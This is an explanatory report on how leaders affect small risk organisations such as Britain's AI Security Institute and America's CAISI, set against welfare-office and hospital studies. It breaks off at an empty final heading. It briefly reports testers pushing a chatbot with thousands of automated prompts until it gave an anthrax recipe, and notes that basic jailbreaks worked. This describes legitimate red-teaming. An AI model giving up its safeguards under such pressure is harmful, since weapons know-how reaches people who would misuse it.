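# Leadership and staffing in small organisations that work on catastrophic risk

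## What these organisations are and what counts as a result

A small specialist risk organisation has up to a few hundred staff, and its main task is to understand, test for, investigate or reduce risks of mass harm. Such organisations deal with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), chemical plants, nuclear weapons sites and biological weapons, among other things. Most belong to governments or serve a treaty, and a few are charities. Many are also governance bodies, meaning they set, check or advise on rules for a risky activity. It is hard to establish how much the quality of their leaders affects what they achieve, because almost nobody has measured this in such organisations. Most of the measurements come from hospitals, welfare offices, banks and firms, and how well they apply to small risk organisations is a matter of judgement.

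### The kinds of body

Government AI testers are the newest kind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading AI models before and after companies release them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile from May 2026, describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. After it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory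 of the US Commerce Department.

Neither tester can compel a company to do anything. AISI works under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). CAISI does the same, and it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

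The European Commission's AI Office also evaluates models, but its main job is to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG, called the office an outlier because no other body in the group had regulatory powers. Those powers grew in August 2026. Since then, companies have had to answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

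The US Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to watch over the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, and the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to find out why chemical plants explode, burn or leak. Both make recommendations. The Secretary of Energy must respond publicly to the nuclear board's recommendations but can reject them. The chemical board cannot fine companies or write regulations. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has no inspectorate. Its support unit, a few people in Geneva, organises meetings and collects the reports that member states send one another.

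Unlike the AI Office, non-profit evaluators such as METR have no legal powers. METR is a Californian group best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) points out that the large AI companies praise outside evaluators but can limit their access or stop using them.

### How large they are

Published counts of AISI's staff range from 100 to 250. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an August 2025 job advert that still used the institute's old name, gives "around 250 staff". The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the June 2026 advert for the top job, gives approximately 200 across research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security, with over 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, probably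 counting only technical staff. Both adverts appear to count the whole institute, so the difference of 50 between them may reflect real shrinkage or a different treatment of secondees and unfilled posts. The later advert's figure is safer to use.

The best guide to CAISI's size is Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. That would put CAISI's staff below about 70. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions under artificial intelligence for 2026, but these cover all of NIST's AI work, so they only give an upper limit for CAISI.

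Accounts of the money also differ, depending on whether they include a federal loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP arrives at about $15 million by adding one year's share of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports £66 million a year, roughly $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That is almost six times the $15 million figure, the ratio Transformer printed, and nearly nine times the $10 million figure, which is close to the Associated Press estimate that CAISI has one-eighth of AISI's funding. Britain's autumn Budget then gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), but calculating a yearly figure would require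 knowing how long that money has to last.

| Body | Staff | Money | Legal powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026, AI Security Institute) | £66m a year (November 2026, AI Security Institute), apart from the £120m in the 2026 Budget | None of its own; tests by agreement (April 2026, Reuters) |
| CAISSI (US) | Probably under 70 (July 2026, inferred from Transformer) | $10m appropriation (fiscal 2026, FedScoop); about $15m with the loan (IFP) | None; tests by agreement (May 2026, NIST) |
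| EU AI Office | Over 140, of whom over 40 work in the safety unit (2026, Pisonero Hernández) | €46.5m to set it up (2024, CFG) | Enforces the AI Act; can demand information and, where necessary, model access (from August 2026, Pisonero Hernández) |

At these sizes, a single appointment matters unusually much. NIST as a whole has about 2,500 full-time posts, so one new manager changes only a tiny part of the judgement and contacts it can draw on. At AISI, which has 200 staff, the director and the chief research officer are jointly responsible for the organisation's strategy, delivery and reputation. With few layers of management, the people who run the tests learn within days which risk the head thinks they should test for first, and few colleagues are in a position to correct that view.

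Contacts are likewise concentrated in a few people. In July 2026 Transformer noted that Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. If she had left, the institute would have lost a direct contact with the prime minister.

A leader's choices have more effect in a small organisation, but people above the leader can still easily overrule them. The head of CAISI, for example, answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI had also begun answering informally to a White House office.

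### From money to less harm

These organisations turn inputs (staff, money, computing power) into outputs (tests, reports, recommendations), which ministers, regulators or companies then use or ignore. If they use them well, less harm follows. Claims of success appear at every stage before the reduction in harm, and they differ a good deal in what they prove.

Some measures of success cover only inputs, such as team size or speed of hiring. AISI advertises itself as the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security. In 2024, CFG judged the new institutes partly by how many days each took to make its senior appointments. Inputs are a fair guide to what an organisation might achieve later, but a well-funded institute with talented staff can still produce nothing that anyone needs.

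Most official claims concern outputs. In its budget submission, NIST proposed to judge CAISSI's extra funding by a single measure, the number of testing and evaluation reports published on frontier models (the most capable ones). It forecast eight reports in 2027, ten in 2028 and twelve a year after that if Congress paid for an expansion, and four or five a year if not. This count is easy to audit but also easily disrupted. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments, although testing continued. The ban would reduce the count of published reports to zero for as long as it lasted, but it need not have affected the number of evaluations completed, the measure NIST had used in May when it announced a total of more than 40.

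There is better evidence that people act on AISI's tests than on CAISSI's. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic. CAISSI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reported that the decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the evaluations had little bearing on it. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the flaws his team finds and then report back. He is not a neutral source, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their 2026 models support his account. They list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI.

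These organisations exist to reduce harm, but almost none can show that they have done so. Repairing a safeguard prevents harm only if someone would have exploited the flaw, the company would not have found it unaided, and the attacker had no other way in. Nobody can observe whether these conditions hold. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is good evidence that its testers are skilled but does not show whether the models are becoming safer. The Chemical Safety Board's effect is somewhat easier to measure, because chemical accidents happen often enough for researchers to compare their frequency before and after companies adopt a recommendation. Researchers have no comparable record for engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape their makers' control.

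When one of these organisations claims a success, it has usually published something or persuaded a company to change something. Persuading a company is worth more than publishing, but both fall some way short of preventing harm.

### The leader's share

An organisation can do well under a poor leader and badly under a good one. A rough way to write this down is

performance = organisation + leader + circumstances,

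where "organisation" covers the staff, budget and mandate (the tasks and legal powers a body has been given) that any head would have inherited, and "circumstances" covers events, political favour and luck. The leader effect is the part of performance that changes because one leader replaces another, with the rest held still.

A director's effect on results is easily confused with the effect of funding. NIST forecasts that CAISSI would publish eight reports in 2027 with the expansion and four without it. A director who arrived along with the money might well get credit for doubling output, even if every other candidate would have done exactly as well. A director could also be blamed for the effects of too little money. IFP estimates that CAISSI would need at least $84 million a year, more than five times what it has, to carry out everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action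 Plan, so most of the shortfall in results would occur under any director.

Comparing AISI with CAISI does not settle the matter either, because they differ in funding, staff and political backing, and each is so young that few people have led it.

Researchers who manage to isolate a leader effect usually report it in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures spread, roughly how far a group's members typically are from its average. If the men in a town average 175 centimetres with an SD of 7, a man of 182 is one SD above average and, if heights follow the usual bell curve (the normal distribution), taller than about 84% of the others. On the same assumption, a leader one SD above average is better than about 84% of leaders. The unit is useful because leadership has no natural scale like centimetres. A leader effect involves two different SDs, one for leaders and one for organisations'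 performance. "A leader one SD better raises performance by 0.1 SD" means that a large step up among leaders goes with a small step up among organisations.

Validity measures how well a selection method finds such people. It is the correlation between a score given at selection and later performance in the job, from 0 (no use) to 1 (perfect). Suppose a café owner marks every applicant out of ten at interview and, a year later, marks how well each one works. If the two sets of marks put people in the same order, with the same gaps between them, the interview has a validity of 1. If the marks are unrelated, its validity is 0, and choosing at random would have worked as well. When validity is 0.4, candidates who score one SD above average at selection will on average perform 0.4 SD above average in the job, with a wide scatter around that.

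### Relying on people or on rules

Choosing a good leader is one of several ways to make a dangerous activity safer. It is a personnel control, which reduces risk by choosing, training or motivating the right people. A structural control reduces risk through powers, rules, budgets or technical barriers that work whoever holds the post. A bus company that hires careful drivers and trains them well is using a personnel control. A device that stops the bus from going faster than 60 miles an hour is a structural control, because it works even if the driver is reckless.

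The AI bodies fall at different points between the two. AISI and CAISI see unreleased models because companies agree to show them, and either side can end the agreement. Access therefore depends largely on whether the companies trust the institute's staff and think their work is good. This is a reason to expect leaders to matter more there, though no one has tested this. The EU AI Office can require companies to let it inspect a model, and it keeps that power when its director changes, but it still relies on the forty-odd people in its safety unit to know what to look for.

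## How a leader changes what a small organisation does

The head of a small risk organisation can change its results by attracting staff, choosing what they work on, gaining access to companies and ministers, deciding what to publish, and deciding whether to give way under pressure. AISI's founders did all of this between 2023 and the first model tests in 2024, and they left an unusually full account of it. Most of that account comes from the people in charge, who were recruiting at the time and had good reason to sound successful.

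The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. In June, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, became its chair. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into AISI.

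### Whom the leader attracts

When Hogarth arrived, the science department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth chose to measure progress by the total years of frontier AI experience in his research team. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted three years in June and, eleven weeks later, more than 50. Hogarth (2023), in *Second progress report*, put the total at 150 by 30 October.

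Jade Leung, one of the October recruits, had led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. She took a large pay cut to join, and told Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, that a public interest body outside the AI companies should decide how society governs their systems.

In July 2023, a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2024, Hogarth recounted this conversation when he announced Irving's appointment as a research director (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). Irving started in April.

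In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for his decision. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought he would have more influence at AISI than at a company, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. Safety work inside companies had made him uneasy because it also speeds up AI development. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

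Neither Leung nor Irving mentioned Hogarth in their public reasons for joining. Both talked about what a government body could do, which ministers had decided before Hogarth arrived. But someone still had to find them and convince them that the civil service would let them do serious research. Their stated reasons may also be incomplete, since Irving's essay ends by inviting readers to apply.

Once a few respected people have joined, others may follow. Hogarth counted on this in February 2024, when he urged researchers to apply if they wanted to work with Leung, Irving and the institute's two other research directors. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel made the same argument about that office. More than 100 days into its setup, it had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a head of its AI safety unit, and they predicted that it would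 struggle to attract talent without a well-qualified leader. Their prediction is plausible, but they did not show that anyone had stayed away for that reason.

Recruiting well does little good if people soon leave. Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 they had agreed to find other ways of collaborating. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the research programme, left after six months. According to Reed (2026), Irving had become chief scientist of Resolution, a new non-profit, by June 2026. Hogarth admitted in October 2023 that the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) could not match what companies paid, so he had to rely on people who cared about its mission.

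### Which questions the body works on

Ministers first announced the Foundation Model Taskforce's £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI, according to a September 2023 statement to the UK Parliament. That month the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to make clear that it would evaluate the risks of the most capable systems.

Sunak was already moving towards this change, so it can't be credited to Hogarth alone. In May 2023 Sunak questioned the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about a declaration they had signed comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Hogarth wrote that the prime minister had given the taskforce its mission.

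The institute's leaders had more freedom over the details. By February 2024 they had settled on four areas for testing:

- misuse, especially for chemical, biological and cyber attacks
- effects on individuals and society
- systems that act with little supervision
- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models

AISI then had 23 technical researchers, fewer than six for each of its four areas if divided evenly. To add a fifth, it would have had to take people off work that had barely begun.

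Irving's arrival is the best example of one person changing the programme. While he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if others were already doing the evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. After he started, he spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, 2024) reported that by November 2024 AISI was inviting outside researchers to collaborate on safety cases. Another research director might have chosen the same subject, but here one can at least trace an idea from a new recruit to the institute's published plans.

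A leader can also choose the wrong questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries. The institute argued that testing a model on its own reveals little about the safety of products built on it, and that AISI should work with the regulators of particular sectors. Hogarth's hiring measure may have contributed to the problem, because it rewarded experience at the frontier of AI, and people with that background are likely to think first of testing models. A chair who had counted years of experience in hospital safety instead would probably have had a different programme.

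### Access to companies and ministers

AISI could not test unreleased models unless companies let it. Sunak obtained the first promises himself at the May 2023 meeting in Downing Street, a month before Hogarth's appointment. TIME reports that he had help from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, who also helped design the taskforce that spring. After the summit, Clifford told MPs that nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

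The original promise of "early or priority access" was vague. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy of a model. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request after realising they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface. TIME reported that officials privately admitted the request had been a mistake. In the compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to enter classified information. Its testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with the first can probably do the same with the second.

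Hogarth, the institute's chair, helped make it trustworthy. The New York Times reported that he had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. If he had kept it, Anthropic's competitors would have had good reason to withhold unreleased models from him.

The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US AI Safety Institute, made this point in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) about the similar promises that the White House obtained in 2023. He argued that outside testing let companies say they were not grading their own homework, and might protect them from liability if something went wrong. Reich was not involved in the negotiations, but if he is right, a much weaker leader might have obtained the same promises.

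Getting companies to keep their promises was harder. Hogarth reported in February 2024 that testing before release had begun. Three months later the Ada Lovelace Institute, relying on press reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the access it requested. Anthropic released Claude 3 without giving AISI time to test it first, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and its co-founder Jack Clark called such testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Outsiders could not easily check these reports, because companies keep unreleased models secret. But by January 2025, TIME could name three models that AISI had tested before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

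The job gave Hogarth access to ministers. He reported to Sunak, and his advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Oliver Ilott, the civil servant who became the taskforce's director, had run the prime minister's domestic private office.

Such connections can disappear after an election. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and his AI adviser Henry de Zoete, who had led the work of setting up the AI Security Institute (AISI), left that month, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. But in November AISI and its American counterpart published their joint pre-release evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The companies' cooperation evidently outlasted Sunak, although the new government also supported the institute.

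### What it publishes and to what standard

The leaders of a testing body decide how much evidence it needs before publishing a finding, who checks the work and what stays secret. AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, eleven months after Hogarth arrived. The results came from tests run in April on publicly available models, in which even basic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) worked, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

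At the same time, AISI released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use. By November, other governments and some leading AI companies had adopted it. The public release helps with quality because outsiders can examine the software and run their own tests, even when AISI keeps its results private.

By then AISI had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests were not "government safety certificates", and Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out every danger. Reich said that he and his colleagues at the US institute were "always at pains" to make the same point. Both institutes were equally careful under different leaders, so the state of the science probably explains more of their caution than either leader's standards do.

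AISI often withheld its findings and what companies had done about them, for reasons of security and intellectual property. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the subject is how to make a weapon, but it prevents outsiders from judging how rigorous the unpublished tests were. Leaders also do not always control publication. In June 2026, for example, the US administration banned CAISI's published assessments.

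### How it acts under pressure

The summit gave the taskforce a fixed deadline. Its team was only 18 weeks old at the end of October 2023, but it prepared ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth described them as initial results. If the taskforce had waited for finished studies, it would have missed an audience of ministers from 28 countries.

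Pressure from companies was harder to handle because AISI needed their goodwill. During the dispute over weights, officials decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered far more than winning the argument. TIME did not identify who made that decision, so it may not have been Hogarth's. Irving later said that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights.

In May 2024, days after the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about a lack of access, Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report that leading companies had shown "real engagement" with pre-release testing. He may have known about tests he could not disclose, or he may have preferred not to embarrass anyone. By keeping any disagreement private, he protected his relationship with the companies but gave up the chance to put public pressure on those that were holding back. A more confrontational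 chair might have gained access sooner, or might have lost it altogether.

A leader who makes a series of reasonable concessions to preserve access can make an organisation timid, so that it has plenty of access but is reluctant to use it. AISI's lack of legal powers makes this more likely, whoever is in charge.

### How much of AISI's early success was leadership?

Herbie Bradley, a former member of AISI's technical staff, explained AISI's success in an interview quoted in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Arc of History*. He recommended starting a new team, because an existing one is probably too tied up in bureaucracy. He said the team needs strong political backing, which AISI had from de Zoete, others in the prime minister's office and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Their support let AISI get around normal procedures, for example by hiring people in ways the department had never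 tried. Bradley also credited incentives such as the summit deadline, and recruits from outside government who were used to working fast. He warned that human resources, contracting and finance departments gradually make such a team resemble the rest of government.

In 2026 he gave a shorter list to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* quotes him as crediting early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. He added funding and left out the deadline, though he may simply have been speaking more briefly. Neither list mentions Hogarth. He could still have mattered on Bradley's account, because somebody had to persuade the outsiders to come and turn political support into exceptions to the rules.

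The money clearly helped AISI grow, but it may not have been essential for attracting well-known researchers or gaining access to companies' models. The US AI Safety Institute had about a tenth of AISI's budget. Reich recalled that Congress had neither authorised nor funded it, that it ran on what he called "couch change" from the Commerce Department, and that Stanford lent him to the government at no cost. Even so, the institute hired Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, in April 2024, and signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. Both companies are American, which gave it an advantage AISI lacked.

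Hogarth's own figures provide some evidence that the summit deadline sped up hiring. His team gained about 100 years of experience in the seven weeks before his late October report and only 18 between November and January. He was chair throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain the slowdown. The end of the rush to the summit could explain it, but so could a shortage of people who were still easy to recruit. Hogarth attributed the slowdown to using the months after the summit to consolidate the team.

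Support from the prime minister's office is the strongest rival explanation. Before Hogarth started, Sunak had provided the money, obtained the first promises of access and decided to hold the summit. His office also released Ilott to run the taskforce. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill called the invitation to world leaders a big play by the prime minister and thought Sunak could justifiably claim some successes.

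This support may even partly explain why Hogarth took the job and was able to recruit. A successful investor is more likely to accept a public post that comes with £100 million and a direct line to the prime minister, and both make it easier for him to hire. Sunak and his advisers probably deserve most of the credit for AISI's existence and its first promises of access. Hogarth's influence was probably greatest in recruitment, and Irving had the clearest individual effect on the research.

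Turning this judgement into percentages would be a mistake. Suppose a taskforce completes 30 good evaluations a year with a strong leader and ample money, but only five if it lacks either or both. Removing either one would reduce the total by 25. The whole gain therefore depends on each of them, and there is no single answer to how much of it came from leadership.

AISI had capable leaders, money, a deadline and political support, so its success cannot show whether all four were necessary or one was enough. Comparing it with other countries' institutes helps only a little. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven more institutes founded in the two years after AISI but called AISI the only well-resourced one.

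To separate a chair's effect on a taskforce from other causes, a government would have to set up a few dozen similar taskforces with the same money, deadline and ministerial support, and assign their chairs by lottery. If the taskforces then differed by more than chance would explain, the chairs would be responsible. The government could also assign budgets by lottery to measure the effect of money.

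Since no government will do this, researchers have to follow many organisations as their leaders change. They need cases in which the budget, mandate and political support stayed roughly the same and, for comparison, similar organisations whose leader stayed over the same years. The reason for each change matters too. If a board dismisses its director after an unusually bad year, results will often improve whoever comes next, so a retirement planned long in advance is much better evidence.

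## How large leader effects are where they have been measured

Large public agencies come closest to the lottery just described, because they run many similar offices and regularly move managers between them. In Italian welfare offices, better managers clearly raised productivity. But in English hospitals, chief executives who did well in one hospital were hardly more likely than others to do well in the next. Nobody has done a comparable study of organisations that exist to prevent disasters, and it is probably impossible because disasters are too rare to show whether one leader prevents more of them than another.

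### Following managers from office to office

The usual method requires managers who have run more than one office. Suppose Anna runs an office that handles 100 claims per worker each month. Bruno replaces her and the figure rises to 110. Bruno may be the better manager, or the office may have been about to improve anyway. If he then moves to a second office and its figure rises from 50 to 55, the evidence that he is the better manager is stronger, because two very different offices each gained 10% when he arrived. If Anna and Bruno had each spent their whole careers in one office, nobody could separate their effects from those of their offices.

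Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, applied this idea to hundreds of Italian welfare offices at once by fitting the equation

ln(P_it) = α_i + τ_t + θ_m(i,t) + u_it

The symbols have these meanings:

- P_it is the productivity of office i in quarter t. Taking its natural logarithm, ln, lets the model add up percentage differences, so a rise of 0.10 in ln(P_it) means that productivity went up by about 10%.
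- α_i covers everything about office i that stays the same throughout, such as its location and the usual quality of its staff.
- τ_t covers whatever affected all offices in quarter t, such as a recession or the summer holidays.
- m(i,t) is the manager who ran office i in quarter t, and θ_m(i,t) is that manager's own effect, which the model assumes he or she carries from office to office.
- u_it is everything left over, including passing shocks such as an outbreak of flu.

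This is a more exact version of the earlier formula, with α for the organisation, θ for the leader, and τ and u for circumstances. The leader effect of replacing Anna with Bruno is his θ minus hers.

The model can only compare managers whose offices are linked by a chain of managers' moves. If no such chain linked offices in Sicily to offices in Piedmont, the data could not show whether a gap between the two regions came from the managers or the offices.

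The method also gives wrong estimates if headquarters moves managers in response to passing shocks. Suppose flu keeps a third of an office at home for three months. Productivity collapses, and headquarters sends in its best manager. Productivity then returns to normal, as it would have under anyone, but the estimate of the new manager's effect includes the recovery. A similar error arises if good managers tend to get offices that are already improving. Always sending the best managers to the worst offices does not bias the estimates if those offices are bad for lasting reasons, because the model already allows for lasting differences through α.

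### Italian welfare offices

Fenizia studied 494 offices of INPS, the Italian social security agency, from 2011 to mid-2017. INPS has 30,000 employees and handles pensions, unemployment insurance, disability benefits and most other welfare payments. The main offices had 115 workers on average and the local branches 16, so these offices are about as large as the AI testing bodies, although they belong to a far bigger organisation.

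INPS measures each office's output by counting the claims it processes and weighting each type by the time it should take. Productivity is this weighted total divided by the number of full-time workers. The measure suits the work unusually well because every office follows the same rules and handles the same kinds of claim.

The managers had few powers. They could assign tasks, check progress and enforce break times, but they could rarely fire anyone, and a hiring freeze had been in force since 2008. About a quarter of the 851 managers moved between offices during the study, and almost 80% of the offices changed manager at least once. An anti-corruption law required managers of main offices to move every five years, which is useful to researchers because the timing of these moves does not depend on the office's recent performance.

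The law did not cover local branches, and there were too few main offices to study alone, so Fenizia had to check whether the other moves were related to shocks or trends. Productivity was roughly flat in the four quarters before a change of manager, then jumped if the new manager was better or dropped if the new manager was worse. The gains from better managers were about as large as the losses from worse ones, but they should have been larger if INPS had been matching managers to the offices that suited them best. Letting each manager have a different effect in each office also barely improved the model's fit.

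A manager one standard deviation (SD) better than another raised an office's productivity by 10%. Managers accounted for about 9% of the variance in productivity, roughly a third as much as lasting differences between offices did. Since the square root of 9% is 0.3, a manager one SD better raised the logarithm of productivity by about 0.3 SD. That amounted to 10% because productivity varied so much between offices, with one at the 90th percentile 2.6 times as productive as one at the 10th.

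About three-quarters of the gain came from doing about the same work with fewer people. Six quarters after a manager 10% better than the previous one took over, the office had 4.9% fewer full-time staff and its output was 1.7% higher, a difference in output too small to distinguish from zero.

Older employees retired, mostly within six months of the new manager's arrival. Managers could not force them out or pay them to leave. Fenizia heard that good managers reassigned prestigious, better-paid tasks from senior staff to younger colleagues who worked faster. Some of the senior staff then reportedly retired because they felt slighted or had lost the extra pay. The retirements are in the data, but this explanation is anecdotal.

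Fenizia also checked whether the gains were real. Under better managers, an index of speed and accuracy did not fall, offices did not work more overtime, and managers did not concentrate on types of claim that earned more credit than they deserved.

The 10% figure is hard to apply to AISI or CAISSI because of how the gain came about. INPS had long-serving staff with secure jobs and a steady supply of routine claims, so an office could lose some of its people and still process as much as before. AISI has had trouble finding and keeping specialists whom companies would pay far more. If 5% of its technical staff left because of a new director, its testing would probably suffer.

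A director's effect at AISI could also be larger than an Italian manager's, because the director can recruit, choose which risks to study and negotiate access. But the Italian managers had clear targets, and bonuses tied to the productivity and quality measures made up 15% to 30% of their salaries. Directors of risk organisations rarely have such clear targets, and two of them could work equally hard towards different goals.

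The total gain from good managers also depends on where they work. Fenizia calculated that moving the best managers to the largest and most productive offices would raise INPS's output by at least 6.9%, because a 10% improvement adds more where there is more output to improve. INPS tended instead to put its better managers in its weaker offices. This is a reason for governments not to assume that their best managers belong in small organisations. But the argument holds only if a unit of output is worth the same everywhere, and one good evaluation of a dangerous AI model may be worth as much as processing a great many pension claims.

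### English hospital chief executives

*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) applied the same approach to data on English public hospitals from 2000 to 2014. These hospitals had about 4,500 employees on average. Their chief executives had considerable freedom to manage and were among the best-paid public servants in Britain. Of the 469 chief executives in the data, 95 had run at least two hospitals for at least two years each.

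Janke and colleagues found that a standard statistical test can detect differences between hospital chiefs even when none exist. On the real data, the test rejected the hypothesis that all chiefs were equally good, and it did so for staffing, waiting times, clinical results, staff satisfaction and finances. To create data with no real differences between chiefs, they kept the dates of each chief's two terms but assigned the terms to hospitals at random, and repeated this 100 times. The test found statistically significant differences every time.

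They also checked directly whether chiefs repeated their results. For each chief, they calculated how much better or worse than expected the first hospital had done, and used this to predict the same figure at the second. The last column of the table shows the results, where 1 would mean that the whole difference carried over and 0 that none of it did.

| Measure | Variation explained by the real chiefs | Variation explained by randomly assigned chiefs | Carry-over to the second hospital |
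|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing and equipment | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| Patient flow, such as waiting times | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.20 |
| Clinical results, such as deaths and infections | 1.7% | 2.0% | −0.04 |
| Staff satisfaction | 5.3% | 7.0% | −0.07 |
| Financial surplus | 19.5% | 13.8% | −0.05 |

Only patient flow showed any sign of carrying over, and the evidence was weak. Some of the apparent carry-over may have come from hospitals choosing chiefs whose experience suited changes already under way.

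With only 95 chiefs, the study could have missed a modest effect. The margin of error for carry-over in clinical results runs from about −0.24 to 0.16, which rules out a strong tendency for chiefs to repeat their successes but not a slight one. For financial surplus, the range is about −0.65 to 0.55, so wide that the study provides almost no evidence either way.

Janke and colleagues considered several reasons why their data might not reveal good chief executives even if some existed. One was that successful chief executives might move to hospitals that nobody could improve. The researchers looked at hospitals with poor ratings, weak finances, a recent merger or an expensive building contract, and found no sign that successful chief executives were more likely to end up in them.

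Short tenure was a more promising explanation. The 95 chiefs typically stayed in a job for about four years, which may be too little time to change a hospital. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, Janke and colleagues reported that chiefs who stayed longer than average seemed to achieve more. This could be because change takes time, but chiefs who missed important government targets risked dismissal, so some may have stayed longer because they were succeeding.

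The match between chief and hospital also seemed to matter. According to VoxEU, chiefs with medical training achieved better clinical quality in teaching hospitals, and chiefs from the private sector achieved better finances in hospitals that faced more competition. Neither group kept its advantage after moving to a different kind of hospital. A model that gives each chief a single θ will miss effects like these because it assumes a chief's ability is the same in every hospital. But comparing enough kinds of chief with enough kinds of hospital will turn up some good matches by chance, so these results need confirming elsewhere.

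Hospital chiefs can have influence. In Chile, deaths appear to have fallen after a reform changed how public hospitals chose their heads. But the English results are a strong reason not to hire a director for a risk organisation mainly because he or she turned round another organisation.

Hospitals and welfare offices differ in ways that could explain why the two studies disagree. A hospital chief has thousands of staff, many of them doctors with considerable independence, and has to improve waiting times, death rates and finances together. An Italian office manager knew most of the staff and had one main number to raise. AISI is close to the Italian offices in size, which is a reason to expect that its director affects what it does. But its work is closer to a hospital's in variety, so the effect may be hard to measure well.

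### Russian procurement officials

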